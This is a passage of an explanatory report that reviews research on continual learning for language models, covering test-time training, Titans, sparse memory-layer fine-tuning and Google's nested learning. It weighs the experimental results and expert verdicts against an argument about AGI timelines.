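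| Main result | Puzzle score up from 18.3% to 47.1% | Average of 52.5% on language and common-sense tests, against 48.6% for the transformer | Lower prediction error than full attention up to 128,000 tokens, and 2.7 times faster at reading a text of that length |
| Against full attention | Works on top of it; lost on evaluating Boolean expressions (80.4% against 85.7%) | No full-attention model in its needle-retrieval comparison | Lost heavily on needle retrieval |

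The puzzles in the first column come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each one shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Akyürek and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter for every puzzle. To get enough training examples, they hide each pair in turn and have the model predict it from the others, then create more exercises by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. Part of the gain comes from a final vote, in which the model answers several transformed versions of the puzzle and the most common answers are selected.

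When combined with a system that writes programs, the method scored 61.9 per cent on the public puzzles, about the human average, but only 47.5 per cent on a set the organisers withhold. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that similar fine-tuning roughly tripled accuracy on ARC's private puzzles and helped win the 2023 contest. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) continues this line of work with a controlled study of two newer systems.

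A side experiment by Akyürek and colleagues is more relevant to learning a job. When they trained one shared adapter on all the ARC puzzles, the model solved seven fewer of the 80 test puzzles than it did with a separate adapter for each puzzle. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks, sharing an adapter helped. They suggest that ARC puzzles look alike but need different rules, so the lessons conflict, while the verbal tasks come with instructions that distinguish them. An office job probably includes many tasks of both kinds.

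François Chollet, who devised ARC, and his co-authors directly assessed this version in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). They expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their original training. They also described it as "shallow recombination" of building blocks already in the weights. Their judgement of it as a puzzle-solving technique is favourable, but it is little evidence about whether a model could improve over months as a worker does.

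### How well the reading versions work

The Titans result in the table improves on a plain transformer, but by less on its closest competitor, a hybrid of attention and a simpler recurrent memory. That hybrid, with the same number of weights, averaged 51.4 per cent. Titans had a larger lead on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model has to find one fact planted in a long, irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, its best variant scored between 95 and 98 per cent on three such tests. An earlier test-time memory without momentum or decay scored 88 per cent on the easiest test and 0 per cent on the hardest.

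Titans also beat GPT-4 on BABILong, which requires a model to combine facts scattered through a very long document. In one set of results, Titans had been fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks and GPT-4 had not, but Behrouz and colleagues also report a lead in a second set without that advantage.

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tried to rebuild Titans independently and got less favorable results. They had to guess at several details because Google had released no code. Adding the memory raised their model's ranking score for film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.44, roughly level with an established system at 0.45. When predicting hidden words in news articles, the full model and the baseline performed almost identically. The memory helped fairly consistently, but mostly by offsetting the damage from cutting the text into chunks. Limited hardware kept their texts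 to 512 tokens or fewer, so the study was a poor test of a design meant for millions of tokens.

End-to-end test-time training, the method of Tandon and colleagues, has been tested in a more demanding comparison. Their model attends to the last 8,000 tokens and, after every 1,000, takes a gradient step on a quarter of its layers. Each of those layers also has a second block of weights that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release. The outer loop runs these updates on a training text, measures the error along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce the error after updating.

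In a small experiment with a model that had no attention, updating during reading barely helped without this rehearsal. With it, the model performed almost as well as one with full attention. The amount of storage also matters. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as texts grew longer, but updating six was.

Most of the method's advantage over full attention came from the early part of each text, and it was already there before the first update. The researchers' explanation is that their model's initial weights need only suit the next stretch of text, while a frozen model's weights must suit everything that might follow. By the end of a long text, the two models were almost equal. Keeping up with full attention while using much less computation per token is an achievement, but the experiment doesn't show that the method gets more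 out of a long text.

The end-to-end model failed almost completely at needle retrieval. At 128,000 tokens, it found a planted pass-key 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for full attention. A model with the same short attention window and no test-time training scored 7 per cent, so the updates did not help with this kind of recall. Tandon and colleagues regard this as a result of compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant.

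The model would probably retain the manager's remark about April better than a pass-key, because the remark helps it predict the text of later reports. It would retain a supplier's new bank account number, mentioned once in March and needed in June, no better than a pass-key.

These scores are hard to reconcile with those for Titans. Tandon and colleagues consider one of their baselines, which stores keys and values, similar in construction to Titans, but it found the pass-key only 43 per cent of the time at 16,000 tokens. The Titans paper reports 98 per cent for its best variant on the same kind of test. Tandon and colleagues did not run Titans itself, and momentum, decay or differences in training might explain the gap.

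Their method is also 3.4 times slower to train than an ordinary transformer at 8,000 tokens, about the length of text companies use for most of their training. This is because the outer loop has to differentiate through the inner loop's gradient steps. The researchers think they could instead start from an existing transformer and add the rehearsal at the end, but left this for later work.

### What is left after the session

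The ARC method discards the updated weights by design. The Titans and end-to-end experiments also start each text from the weights the outer loop produced. If the finance manager's assistant worked this way, Monday's correction would change its weights, but on Tuesday it would start again from the released version. It would fail the first condition for defeating premise 3, which is doing better work with an empty context window.

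Used like this, test-time training is an alternative to long context windows, not to an employee's months of practice. It still affects premise 2 of Patel's argument, because one of his objections to relying on ever longer contexts was that the stored text takes up too much memory. A test-time memory stays the same size however much the model reads. In the 760-million-weight version of the end-to-end model, 88 million weights change, which take up about 176 megabytes at two bytes each. The memory also discards most detail, as Patel says people do when they learn. If the method worked at commercial scale, it would help the researchers who are betting on context.

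The equations don't require a reset. A company could save the updated weights when the manager logs off and load them the next morning. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work on a robot that learned from a video of its own workstation and improved much more when its weights carried over from one moment to the next. They also describe a person's commute as both a test and training for the next day's commute, and they want machine learning to drop the boundary between testing and training in the same way. Their goals therefore include lasting, personal learning, even though their language experiments stop at the end of a text.

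It is unclear whether saved weights would stay useful for months, since the longest text in the end-to-end experiments was about the length of one book. Decay could be a problem for Titans. At a constant rate of only 0.1 per cent per token, about 0.005 per cent of a stored association would remain after 10,000 tokens. Titans can lower the rate depending on the token, but it learned to do so on training texts of 4,000 tokens, so its training did not reward retaining information for months.

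The closest thing to a direct test had discouraging results. Di Nepi and colleagues trained their version of Titans on 30 per cent of a news collection, then froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. They suspect that the frozen network kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. The model was small, and Titans isn't meant to make repeated passes over a news archive, so this is not strong evidence about a larger system. But it does suggest that letting the memory keep updating will not be enough by itself.

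### Who found it promising

Google makes the strongest claims. Its *Titans + MIRAS* post says the design lets a model put new details "into its core knowledge instantly", without retraining. This overstates the paper, in which the core network stays fixed during use and new details go into a separate memory that decays. Tandon and colleagues, who also support test-time training but take a competing approach, complain that designs built on keys and values, in which they include Titans and Nested Learning, have led many people to think test-time training is about memorizing when it should be about generalizing.

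In *Remember*, an opinion column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, a writer who disclaimed any expertise in machine learning called Titans a "major breakthrough". The writer asks how a model could combine what it learns from many users at once, and whether an attacker could poison it with false information. The first problem arises only if all users share the changing weights. Giving each user a separate memory would avoid it, but then copies of the model would no longer pool their lessons, which Patel's route from on-the-job learning to rapid superintelligence requires.

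Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is the most senior person with a reported view. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, he mentioned Titans as something Google could incorporate into future Gemini models. This second-hand report shows that he took the paper seriously, but not that Google planned to use Titans or what he thought about AGI timelines.

The essay, published on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, connects continual learning to timelines most explicitly. Its author expected techniques like those in Titans, and in Google's later model Hope, to reach frontier models soon. The essay compares continual learning to the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which many people credit with faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The author thought the path to AGI might be shorter than people expected if learning in the weights scaled and no other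 major obstacle appeared.

The essay's argument depends mostly on those conditions. At the time, the author had found nobody using Titans with more computing power than the original paper. (Researchers have since adapted the design for other uses, such as *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies its memory to reinforcement learning from recorded data.) The author also goes beyond the experiments by imagining firms that pay to keep a model continually updated on their code, documents and messages, and suggests that even a single task lasting several days might justify the cost of separate weights. Such a product is plausible, but the papers contain no evidence that the model would get better at its work.

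Seth Herd, who has written about how memory would affect the alignment of language-model agents, welcomed the essay in a comment. He thought that with knowledge held in a firm's own weights, the model would no longer be like an intern perpetually on the first day, because that knowledge would include the firm's unwritten ways of getting things done. But he said nobody knows how much continual learning would be needed, or how good it would have to be, to change the rate of progress.

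Another commenter argued that the bottleneck is data. On this view, Titans might already be capable of a crude form of continual learning without anyone knowing, because it was trained on web pages, books and similar documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better the next time. A model trained on long records of such improvement might learn to learn from them. The commenter saw two other routes, reinforcement learning and an architecture with a stronger built-in tendency to learn, and thought end-to-end test-time training came closest to the second.

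Another participant in the discussion replied that the data would come from deployment. Deployment would supply the lessons themselves, but the objection concerns the outer loop, in which a model learns how to learn before it is deployed. The small experiment by Tandon and colleagues gives the objection some support, since the same updates were nearly useless or nearly as good as full attention depending on how the outer loop had prepared the model. Their outer loop prepared the model to predict the next token of a book, which it learned to do well.

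No experiment in these papers tests the remedy. If the commenter is right, premise 4 looks weaker, because collecting records of people learning their jobs is slow and expensive but doesn't require a new idea. The resulting model would still need somewhere to store what it learns from one day to the next.

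## Memory layers: writing new facts into a few parameters

A memory layer lets a model keep what it learns from one day to the next. The layer is part of the model's ordinary weights, so it doesn't reset when a session ends, and it is so large that training can change a few entries and leave the rest alone. In the three-weight example, forgetting happened because both tasks used the weight w. Lin and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, use memory layers to make such sharing less common.

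### How a memory layer works

Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and uses all of its weights for every one. A memory layer replaces this network with a large table. Each row of the table, called a slot, has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. Attention and Titans compute their keys and values from the text the model is reading, whereas those in a memory layer are weights that the model learns in training and keeps afterwards.

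For each token, the layer computes a query q, compares it with the keys, and selects the few slots whose keys match best. It then outputs

y = Σ p<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>

where the sum runs over the selected slots, v<sub>i</sub> is the value in slot i, and p<sub>i</sub> is that slot's share of the output, larger for a closer match. The shares add up to 1. In the model that Lin and colleagues trained, the table has a million slots with 1,024 numbers in each value. Four separate queries select 32 slots each, so a token reads at most 128 slots, about one in 8,000.

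Comparing a query with a million keys for every token would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a shortcut that builds each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys combine into a million full keys, but the layer finds the best matches by comparing the halves of the query with only 2,000 half-keys. With one such layer, a 12-layer transformer outperformed a 24-layer one and ran twice as fast.

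In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) enlarged the table to as many as 128 billion weights and trained on up to a trillion tokens. Their models outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation, with the largest gains on factual tasks. Several of the same researchers then worked with Lin on using the table for learning after a model's release.

### Choosing the slots to train

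Lin and colleagues found that the simplest approach, fine-tuning every slot the model reads while processing the new material, still caused forgetting. The model can read anywhere from a thousand to a million slots for a single batch of training text, and some of them serve general purposes, such as predicting sentence structure.

To find the slots specific to the new material, they borrowed a formula from document search called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A search engine uses it to give weight to words that are common in one document and rare in others. For slots, the score is

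s(i) = (c(i) / C) × log((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

where c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads slot i, C is the batch's total number of reads, N is the number of background batches taken from ordinary pretraining text, and n(i) is how many of those read slot i at least once.

Suppose a batch contains many rewordings of the finance manager's remark that the financial year begins in April. The example below uses invented counts of three slots, 100 reads and 999 background batches.

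| Slot | Reads in the new batch | Background batches that read it | Score (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 999 | 0.5 × log 1 = 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 × log 100 ≈ 1.38 |
| 3 | 20 | 99 | 0.2 × log 10 ≈ 0.46 |

If the method is allowed to train only one slot, it trains slot 2. The batch reads slot 1 most often, but so does other text, so changing slot 1 would disturb how the model handles all kinds of text. All three slots still contribute to the output, but training changes only the value in slot 2 and leaves the keys and the rest of the model frozen.

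When Lin and colleagues ranked slots by raw read counts instead, the model learned about as well but forgot more. The difference grew when they trained only 50 slots at a time.

The background counts stay the same during fine-tuning, which may be a weakness over a long period. They protect what the model learned before release, but a slot that stored a lesson last week still counts as rarely used, so next week's lesson can overwrite it. A developer could presumably add each lesson to the background counts as the model learns it.

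### A thousand trivia facts

The main experiment is the trivia test in which full fine-tuning and LoRA caused severe forgetting. Lin and colleagues gave a third model a memory layer in the middle and taught it the same 1,000 facts from the TriviaQA quiz collection. Each training step used 64 paraphrases of one fact and changed 500 slots. The researchers measured forgetting with general questions from a set called NaturalQuestions. They scored answers by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

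The NaturalQuestions score fell by 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning, 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent with full fine-tuning. The model with the memory layer learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

These are relative falls from a low starting point. The ordinary model scored about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions when the learning rate was too small to change it noticeably, so an 89 per cent fall takes its score to roughly 0.015. The model with the memory layer started somewhat higher.

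The methods also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes in the weights. Sparse memory fine-tuning did best with plain gradient descent, while full fine-tuning and LoRA did best with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. In one run with plain gradient descent, LoRA's NaturalQuestions score fell by only about a third, to 0.09, but LoRA reached just 0.58 on the new facts, where sparse memory fine-tuning exceeded 0.7. The memory layer also kept its advantage when every method used AdamW. The advantage therefore seems real, but LoRA's 71 per cent drop came with learning more of the new facts, and it forgets much less in a run where it learns fewer of them.

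A second experiment used 1,824 passages from Wikipedia. The researchers generated varied study material for each passage and let each step change 10,000 slots. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did much better with this richer material and matched the memory layer on questions about the passages, but still forgot more.

Lin and colleagues also looked at how many slots a fact occupies. They counted the slots that the model read for every paraphrase of a fact and read again when answering the question about it. The count was usually between 100 and 500. It was 169 for the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, though training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

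A table with a million slots would hold 2,000 facts if each fact needed 500 slots of its own, or 40,000 if each needed 25. Neither figure is a limit, because facts can share slots and a commercial model could have a much bigger table. But a thousand facts is too few to show what happens as the table fills up over months of use.

The researchers did not try to teach the model a skill or train it on one job after another, and their model was a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

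### A smaller model and a medical exam

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an openly available model with half a billion weights. They trained it on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of four-option medical exam questions, and tested it on 1,000 others. They measured forgetting with TriviaQA and with perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

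| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory, KL ranking | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF ranking | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

The memory layers again forgot little, but this time they learned less than the other methods. The better of the two memory versions gained 2.5 percentage points (25 more correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions), compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. Each method ran at only one learning rate, so the results don't show whether LoRA would have forgotten as little at a lower rate that gained 2.5 points.

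That version used the group's own ranking, named after KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The ranking compares a slot's share of the reads in the new batch with its share in background text. With the original TF-IDF ranking, the model gained only 0.2 points. It gained 2.5 points when the researchers also let training adjust how strongly the memory influenced the rest of the model, but lost 1.1 points on TriviaQA.

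Differences in how the memory was trained could well explain the weaker learning. Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with its memory layer in place, so it had organised the memory table over a huge amount of text. Gupta and colleagues added three much smaller memory tables to a finished model and prepared them with 50,000 chatbot responses. When they removed the original feed-forward blocks to make room, perplexity rose by about 26 per cent and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points, so the versions in the results table keep those blocks and add the memory alongside. A company that wanted the full benefit might therefore have to plan for the memory layer before pretraining, a much bigger commitment than adding an adapter.

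The same four researchers had reported minimal forgetting a month earlier in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, using a version that did remove the original blocks. There, TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the new material came from TriviaQA, while the KL ranking did better with SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Both papers come from one group working with one small model, and Gupta and colleagues describe theirs as work in progress. The papers support the claim that training few slots limits forgetting, but they are weaker support for the claim that it does so without hindering learning.

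### Generalization and integration

Jessy Lin, the original paper's first author, thinks that people mostly want a system they can teach like an intern, and that perhaps none of the field's classic formulations matches this (blog post, *The Continual Learning Problem*, 2025). She divides the problem into two parts.

The first is generalization, or working out what a model should learn from a piece of experience. If a model trains on the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", it could learn only that the word "Hawaii" follows those words. Paraphrases help because they vary the wording and leave the fact unchanged. Lin says researchers now understand this well for facts. She doesn't know what the equivalent would be for a mathematics textbook, or how the weights should change when an agent tries a programming problem and fails.

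The second part is integration, which means fitting the new lesson in with what the model already knows. Lin prefers this word to "forgetting" because a model sometimes ought to overwrite what it knew, as when a country elects a new president. A system that only adds knowledge would never forget, but it would accumulate contradictions and fail to use one lesson to improve another. The finance manager's correction is delicate because the assistant should change its view of when her firm's first quarter starts but keep assuming that most other firms' first quarters start in January.

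Lin says that her paper addresses the second part, integration. Its experiments relied on people to handle the first part beforehand by supplying paraphrases of the trivia and generated study material for the Wikipedia passages. They also tested only some of integration, since they measured whether the model kept old knowledge but not whether it could replace that knowledge selectively.

She calls fact learning "table stakes", a test any method must pass before anyone takes it further, and agrees that retrieval is a more natural choice for a user who only wants facts. She expects memory layers to work better in larger models, because small ones have to pack several unrelated things into the same weights. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested it in either the original work or the re-implementation. She also asks for better benchmarks and says research on models that learn in the real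 world is only just beginning.

Her later work puts less weight on this architecture. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* (2026) lists her among the founders of Engram, which trains models on what a team knows. Another founder, Dan Biderman, led the earlier study that found LoRA learns less and forgets less. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with her and Biderman, Lin mentions sparse architectures alongside LoRA and other adapters as tools the company can use. The reason may be practical rather than a loss of confidence in memory layers, since Engram works most easily with open models that other companies have already trained, and those rarely come with a memory table.

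When asked what would count as a breakthrough, the lead researcher on the memory-layer paper described an intern that people can teach and that actually gets better, and said "everybody's waiting to see that". So in 2026 she did not think that anyone had yet met Patel's standard.

### Facts and the job

Few outsiders have judged sparse memory fine-tuning directly. The newsletter Turing Post picked it and Nested Learning as two approaches worth attention, which is favourable but is little evidence of how far either goes toward solving continual learning.

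The general verdicts are more critical. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for businesses, reviewed ideas for changing a model's internal representations without breaking the parts that rely on them, and concluded that "none of them escape the fundamental tradeoff". It recommends narrow expert models, in which any forgetting stays local. Lin and colleagues' results fit a milder version of Baseten's conclusion. Their method generally forgot more when pushed to learn more, but it forgot less than the alternatives for the same amount of learning.

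Bing Liu told Transformer that all current methods still depend on people feeding the model neatly packaged data. He thinks human-level learning requires a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in the lesson without overwriting old ones. Sparse memory fine-tuning makes progress on the last requirement. In their 2025 workshop talk, *Memory as the Missing Piece in Continual Learning*, Dorovatas and Aljundi questioned the focus on weights, arguing that a model can also adapt quickly through its context and other forms of memory.

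For the timelines debate, the main objection is that Lin and colleagues made progress on catastrophic forgetting, the classical problem in continual learning, while Patel was asking for an assistant that improves at its job. The method would fix a specific mistake, but so would adding a line to a saved profile. The experiments did not compare the updated model with a frozen one that could look the facts up, and the frozen one might well do better on isolated facts.

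Lin partly answers this in her interview. She doesn't think facts and skills can be firmly separated, because a model that has to look up every basic fact can't get far in a chain of thought. She also thinks some associations can form only in the weights. An employee who hears about a colleague's project may remember related work that nobody asked about, while a retrieval system finds only what someone thinks to search for. This is a good argument for storing knowledge in weights and makes the trivia experiment more relevant than it first appears, but it doesn't explain how a model would learn from a report that the directors disliked.

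The medical exam comes closest to testing whether the model got better at a task, because the model had to answer questions it hadn't trained on. The method learned roughly half as much as LoRA on this exam, despite training on 60,000 questions with marked answers, which is far more feedback than one finance manager could give. The shortfall is probably due in part to the model being small and the memory being added late, so the result doesn't rule out learning skills this way, but it gives no reason to expect it.

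Less forgetting would still help researchers working on the rest of the problem. Seth Herd, commenting on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, suggested that developers could build skills cheaply by fine-tuning a model on selected parts of its experience, but warned of "large interference problems". If training only a few memory slots prevented most of that interference, researchers could try many small lessons on a model without ruining it, and find out sooner whether the lessons together improve its work. That weakens premise 4 a little but does not weaken premise 3.

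Some researchers are trying to add skills without a shared table. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) describes a system that trains a new LoRA adapter for each family of skills, freezes it, and separately trains the part that chooses which adapter to use. The design follows from a finding that a model can often still perform an old skill after losing the ability to call it up from a request. This finding fits the argument in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that interference often leaves old knowledge recoverable. Freezing the adapters protects old skills completely, but it also prevents later experience from improving them. Lin had pointed out in 2025 that real work doesn't arrive divided into tasks, so it is unclear when a system with a collection of adapters should add a new one and when it should update an old one.

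## Nested learning: parts of a model that update at different speeds

Nested learning, Google's proposal, protects old knowledge by limiting how often weights change, whereas sparse memory fine-tuning limits which weights change. Some parts of the model update every few tokens and soon lose new information, while others update rarely and keep it longer. Researchers gave more direct verdicts on nested learning than on the other three proposals.

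### Between attention and frozen layers

The parts of an ordinary transformer update at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing after the session, while the feed-forward layers never change after release. Behrouz and colleagues describe these as update frequencies of infinity and zero. Their "continuum memory system" adds speeds in between by replacing each feed-forward layer with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals.

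A block with an interval of C tokens keeps its weights fixed while the model reads C tokens, then changes them once:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − Σ η<sub>t</sub> ∇ℓ<sub>t</sub>(θ<sub>old</sub>)

θ stands for the block's weights, and the sum runs over the last C tokens. Each term is the ordinary training step for one token. The block accumulates these steps and applies them together.

This example uses three blocks that update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. The finance manager's correction about April arrives at token 1,000. The last column assumes that each later update erases a tenth of what a block had stored about the correction. Both the intervals and the one-tenth rate are illustrative, and the intervals don't come from the paper.

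| Block's interval | Update that takes in the correction | Further updates by token 4,096 | Share of the correction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | Token 1,008 | 193 | Almost none |
| 256 tokens | Token 1,024 | 12 | 28% |
| 4,096 tokens | Token 4,096 | 0 | 100% |

The fast block can use the correction almost immediately but soon loses it, while the slow block gets it late and keeps it. However, the correction is only a small part of the 4,096 tokens used to update the slow block, so it may have little effect there.

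A simpler design would update every block at every token and give the slow ones a smaller step size. In a February 2026 talk on the group's work, the host asked why they hadn't done this. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, gave the example of a long mathematical text in which ten tokens contain the answer. A small step size would give those tokens the same weak update as everything else, whereas with separate intervals the fast blocks can learn them at full strength while the slow blocks preserve the wider context. His evidence came indirectly, from an optimizer the group had built on the same principle, which worked better with different intervals than with different step sizes.

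Behrouz and colleagues also argue that the model can recover lost knowledge. When an update erases something from a fast block, the slower blocks still hold it because their weights haven't changed yet. Training before release links the starting weights of all the blocks, and the researchers think this lets the knowledge return to the fast block. None of their experiments directly measures this recovery.

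Hope, their test model, comes in two versions. Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and adds the multi-speed blocks. The full version also replaces attention with a modified Titans memory. In Titans, frozen parts of the network compute the keys and values, but in the full version of Hope those parts also change as the model processes input. This might help with the mismatch that Di Nepi and colleagues suspected between the frozen network and the changing memory in their reconstruction of Titans.

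On ordinary language tests, this self-modification contributed more than the multi-speed blocks. Freezing the part that computes the values lowered Hope's average accuracy from 58.1 to 55.1 per cent, while removing the multi-speed blocks lowered it only to 57.3 per cent. The group did not repeat this comparison on its continual-learning tests, where the blocks should matter more.

### Hope trained from scratch

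Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope with 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table compares Hope with a transformer and with a version of Titans without attention.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language and common-sense tests, 760 million weights | 50.1% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| The same average, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
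| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, 1.3 billion weights (lower is better) | 17.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| Finding a pass-key in 16,000 tokens | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Finding one of several keyed items in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| Recalling details from web pages (SWDE) | 71.4% | 60.8% | 65.9% |

Hope is the better general language model in this comparison, although its lead over Titans is small and seems to depend partly on which version of Titans it is compared with. The earlier Titans paper reported an average of 52.5 per cent for its best design at the smaller size, about level with Hope's 52.3, though the two papers' averages may not be strictly comparable.

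Hope is much worse than a transformer at exact recall, except on the pass-key test. Tandon and colleagues' model had the same weakness, probably for the same reason. Hope-Attention, which keeps attention, doesn't have this weakness. It scored within about three points of the transformer on every needle test except the pass-key, which it found every time. Outside the pass-key test, these results show that the multi-speed blocks neither help nor hurt much, although Behrouz and colleagues take them as support for the blocks.

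The most striking long-context result is on BABILong, the scattered-facts test. Hope maintained its performance at 10 million tokens, while GPT-4 and other large models failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. However, the group fine-tuned Hope, but not the large models, on the benchmark, and they say that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

### Giving Llama 3 more speeds

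The continual-learning tests used versions of Meta's Llama 3 with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers assigned the models' existing feed-forward layers to different update intervals, then trained the models on 15 billion more tokens. A company could therefore reduce the cost of trying the method by using a model it already has. Memory layers, by contrast, seem to work best when the developer includes them from the start.

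One set of tests was class-incremental learning, in which a model meets new categories a few at a time and must eventually tell all of them apart. The researchers used three collections of short texts:

- CLINC has 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, on subjects such as banking and travel.
- Banking has 77 kinds of customer query, such as how to reset a card's PIN.
- DBpedia has summaries of Wikipedia articles on 70 kinds of subject. The researchers used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

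Hope was more accurate on all three than elastic weight consolidation (which resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks), InCA (which adds a separate learner outside the language model), and ordinary Llama 3 using in-context learning. The ordinary Llama had been trained on the same 15 billion additional tokens, so the extra training can't explain Hope's advantage over it. But the task was to sort short texts into categories that people had already defined and labelled. An assistant could learn to do this well without getting any better at drafting a quarterly report.

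In a second set of tests, the models answered questions about fictional patient records and scientific papers and searched long texts for several planted items. Hope did better than in-context learning at every setting, and adding more update speeds generally improved results. The researchers suggest that updating the slowest block every 2,000 tokens may be the best compromise, since it performs almost as well as updating it every 512 and takes much less computation. They left out Cartridges, a competing method that sometimes beats in-context learning, because Hope uses more memory and the two methods need very different amounts of computation. The results therefore don't show that Hope is the best use of a given amount of computation.

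The experiment closest to learning a skill used two languages that the models could barely translate beforehand, Manchu and Kalamang. Each model received material on a language and then translated phrases into English. The researchers scored the translations with ChrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a correct one. When the models received one language at a time, Hope matched or beat ordinary in-context learning. When they received both languages in sequence before the test, the score for in-context learning fell almost to the level reached with pretraining alone. Hope did better with each update speed the researchers added, and with three speeds it nearly matched the score that in-context learning had reached on a single language.

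Behrouz and colleagues call the ordinary model's collapse catastrophic forgetting. But its weights hadn't changed, and attention keeps everything that is still in the context window. The material on the two languages may have interfered with each other, or the earlier material may no longer have fitted in the window. In either case, a user could avoid the problem by loading only the material for the language they need. The single-language test matches this setup, and on it the ordinary model did slightly better than three-speed Hope did after studying both languages. A frozen model with well-organised notes might therefore have done as well as Hope, and ruling that out is one of the conditions for defeating premise 3.

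The tests also cover short periods. In an interview, Behrouz recalled that the group had chosen update intervals of about 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens by intuition. The longest is about five pages of text. An assistant that processed 50,000 tokens each working day would update its slowest block about 24 times a day, or roughly 3,000 times in six months. The design allows for much slower blocks, but nobody has reported how well one retains what it has learned over months of work.

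The tests also didn't include a later session in which the model started with an empty context window. Hope's slower blocks are supposed to keep what ordinary test-time training loses when a new session starts, but whether they do depends on how the blocks are arranged. In one of the three arrangements the paper describes, a block returns to its learned starting weights every time the next slower block completes an interval. A company that wanted the model to remember a correction the next day would have to save the slow blocks' weights for each customer.

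### Five verdicts

Google announced the work in a blog post on 7 November 2025. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented it as a new paradigm for machine learning. Bing Liu, of the University of Illinois Chicago, commented on it to Transformer, which also reported what Behrouz told an investor who asked how far the results went towards continual learning. Chris Paxton, a roboticist who has worked on continual learning for home robots, reviewed the paper in a newsletter post titled *Paper Notes*. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, assessed the work when introducing his interview with Behrouz.

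| Who | Verdict | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Google's blog post | A new paradigm that could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting | Hope is a proof of concept |
| Ali Behrouz, in person | "I doubt that" it is enough for continual learning | It might be |
| Bing Liu | Not a breakthrough, and the idea already existed | It probably makes a model forget a little less |
| Chris Paxton | Fairly far from use on anything beyond toy tasks | It has "a ton of potential" |
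| Nathan Labenz | Conceptual breakthroughs will very probably overtake the debate about whether current designs can scale to AGI | The work is at the proof-of-concept stage |

The paper says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited capacity must lose some old information to make room for new. It calls nested learning "a roadmap rather than a destination". This agrees with Behrouz's own doubt, but it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in Google's announcement that the method could avoid forgetting completely.

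Of the five, only Labenz connects the work with the timeline debate. He thinks the lack of continual learning is arguably the main gap between today's models and an AI that could join a team as a person does, so he largely shares Patel's first premise. He disagrees with Patel about how long the gap will last. His argument is about new research directions in general, with nested learning as the leading example, so it could hold even if Hope itself fails.

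Other enthusiasts were mostly judging the framework, which could be useful to researchers for years even if the first model built on it can't learn a job. The host of the February talk predicted that the paper would stand the test of time because it treats a model's architecture and its training algorithm as versions of the same thing, a memory that links one set of items to another. Researchers could then design both systematically. Labenz also reports that Jeff Dean called the work a possible paradigm shift.

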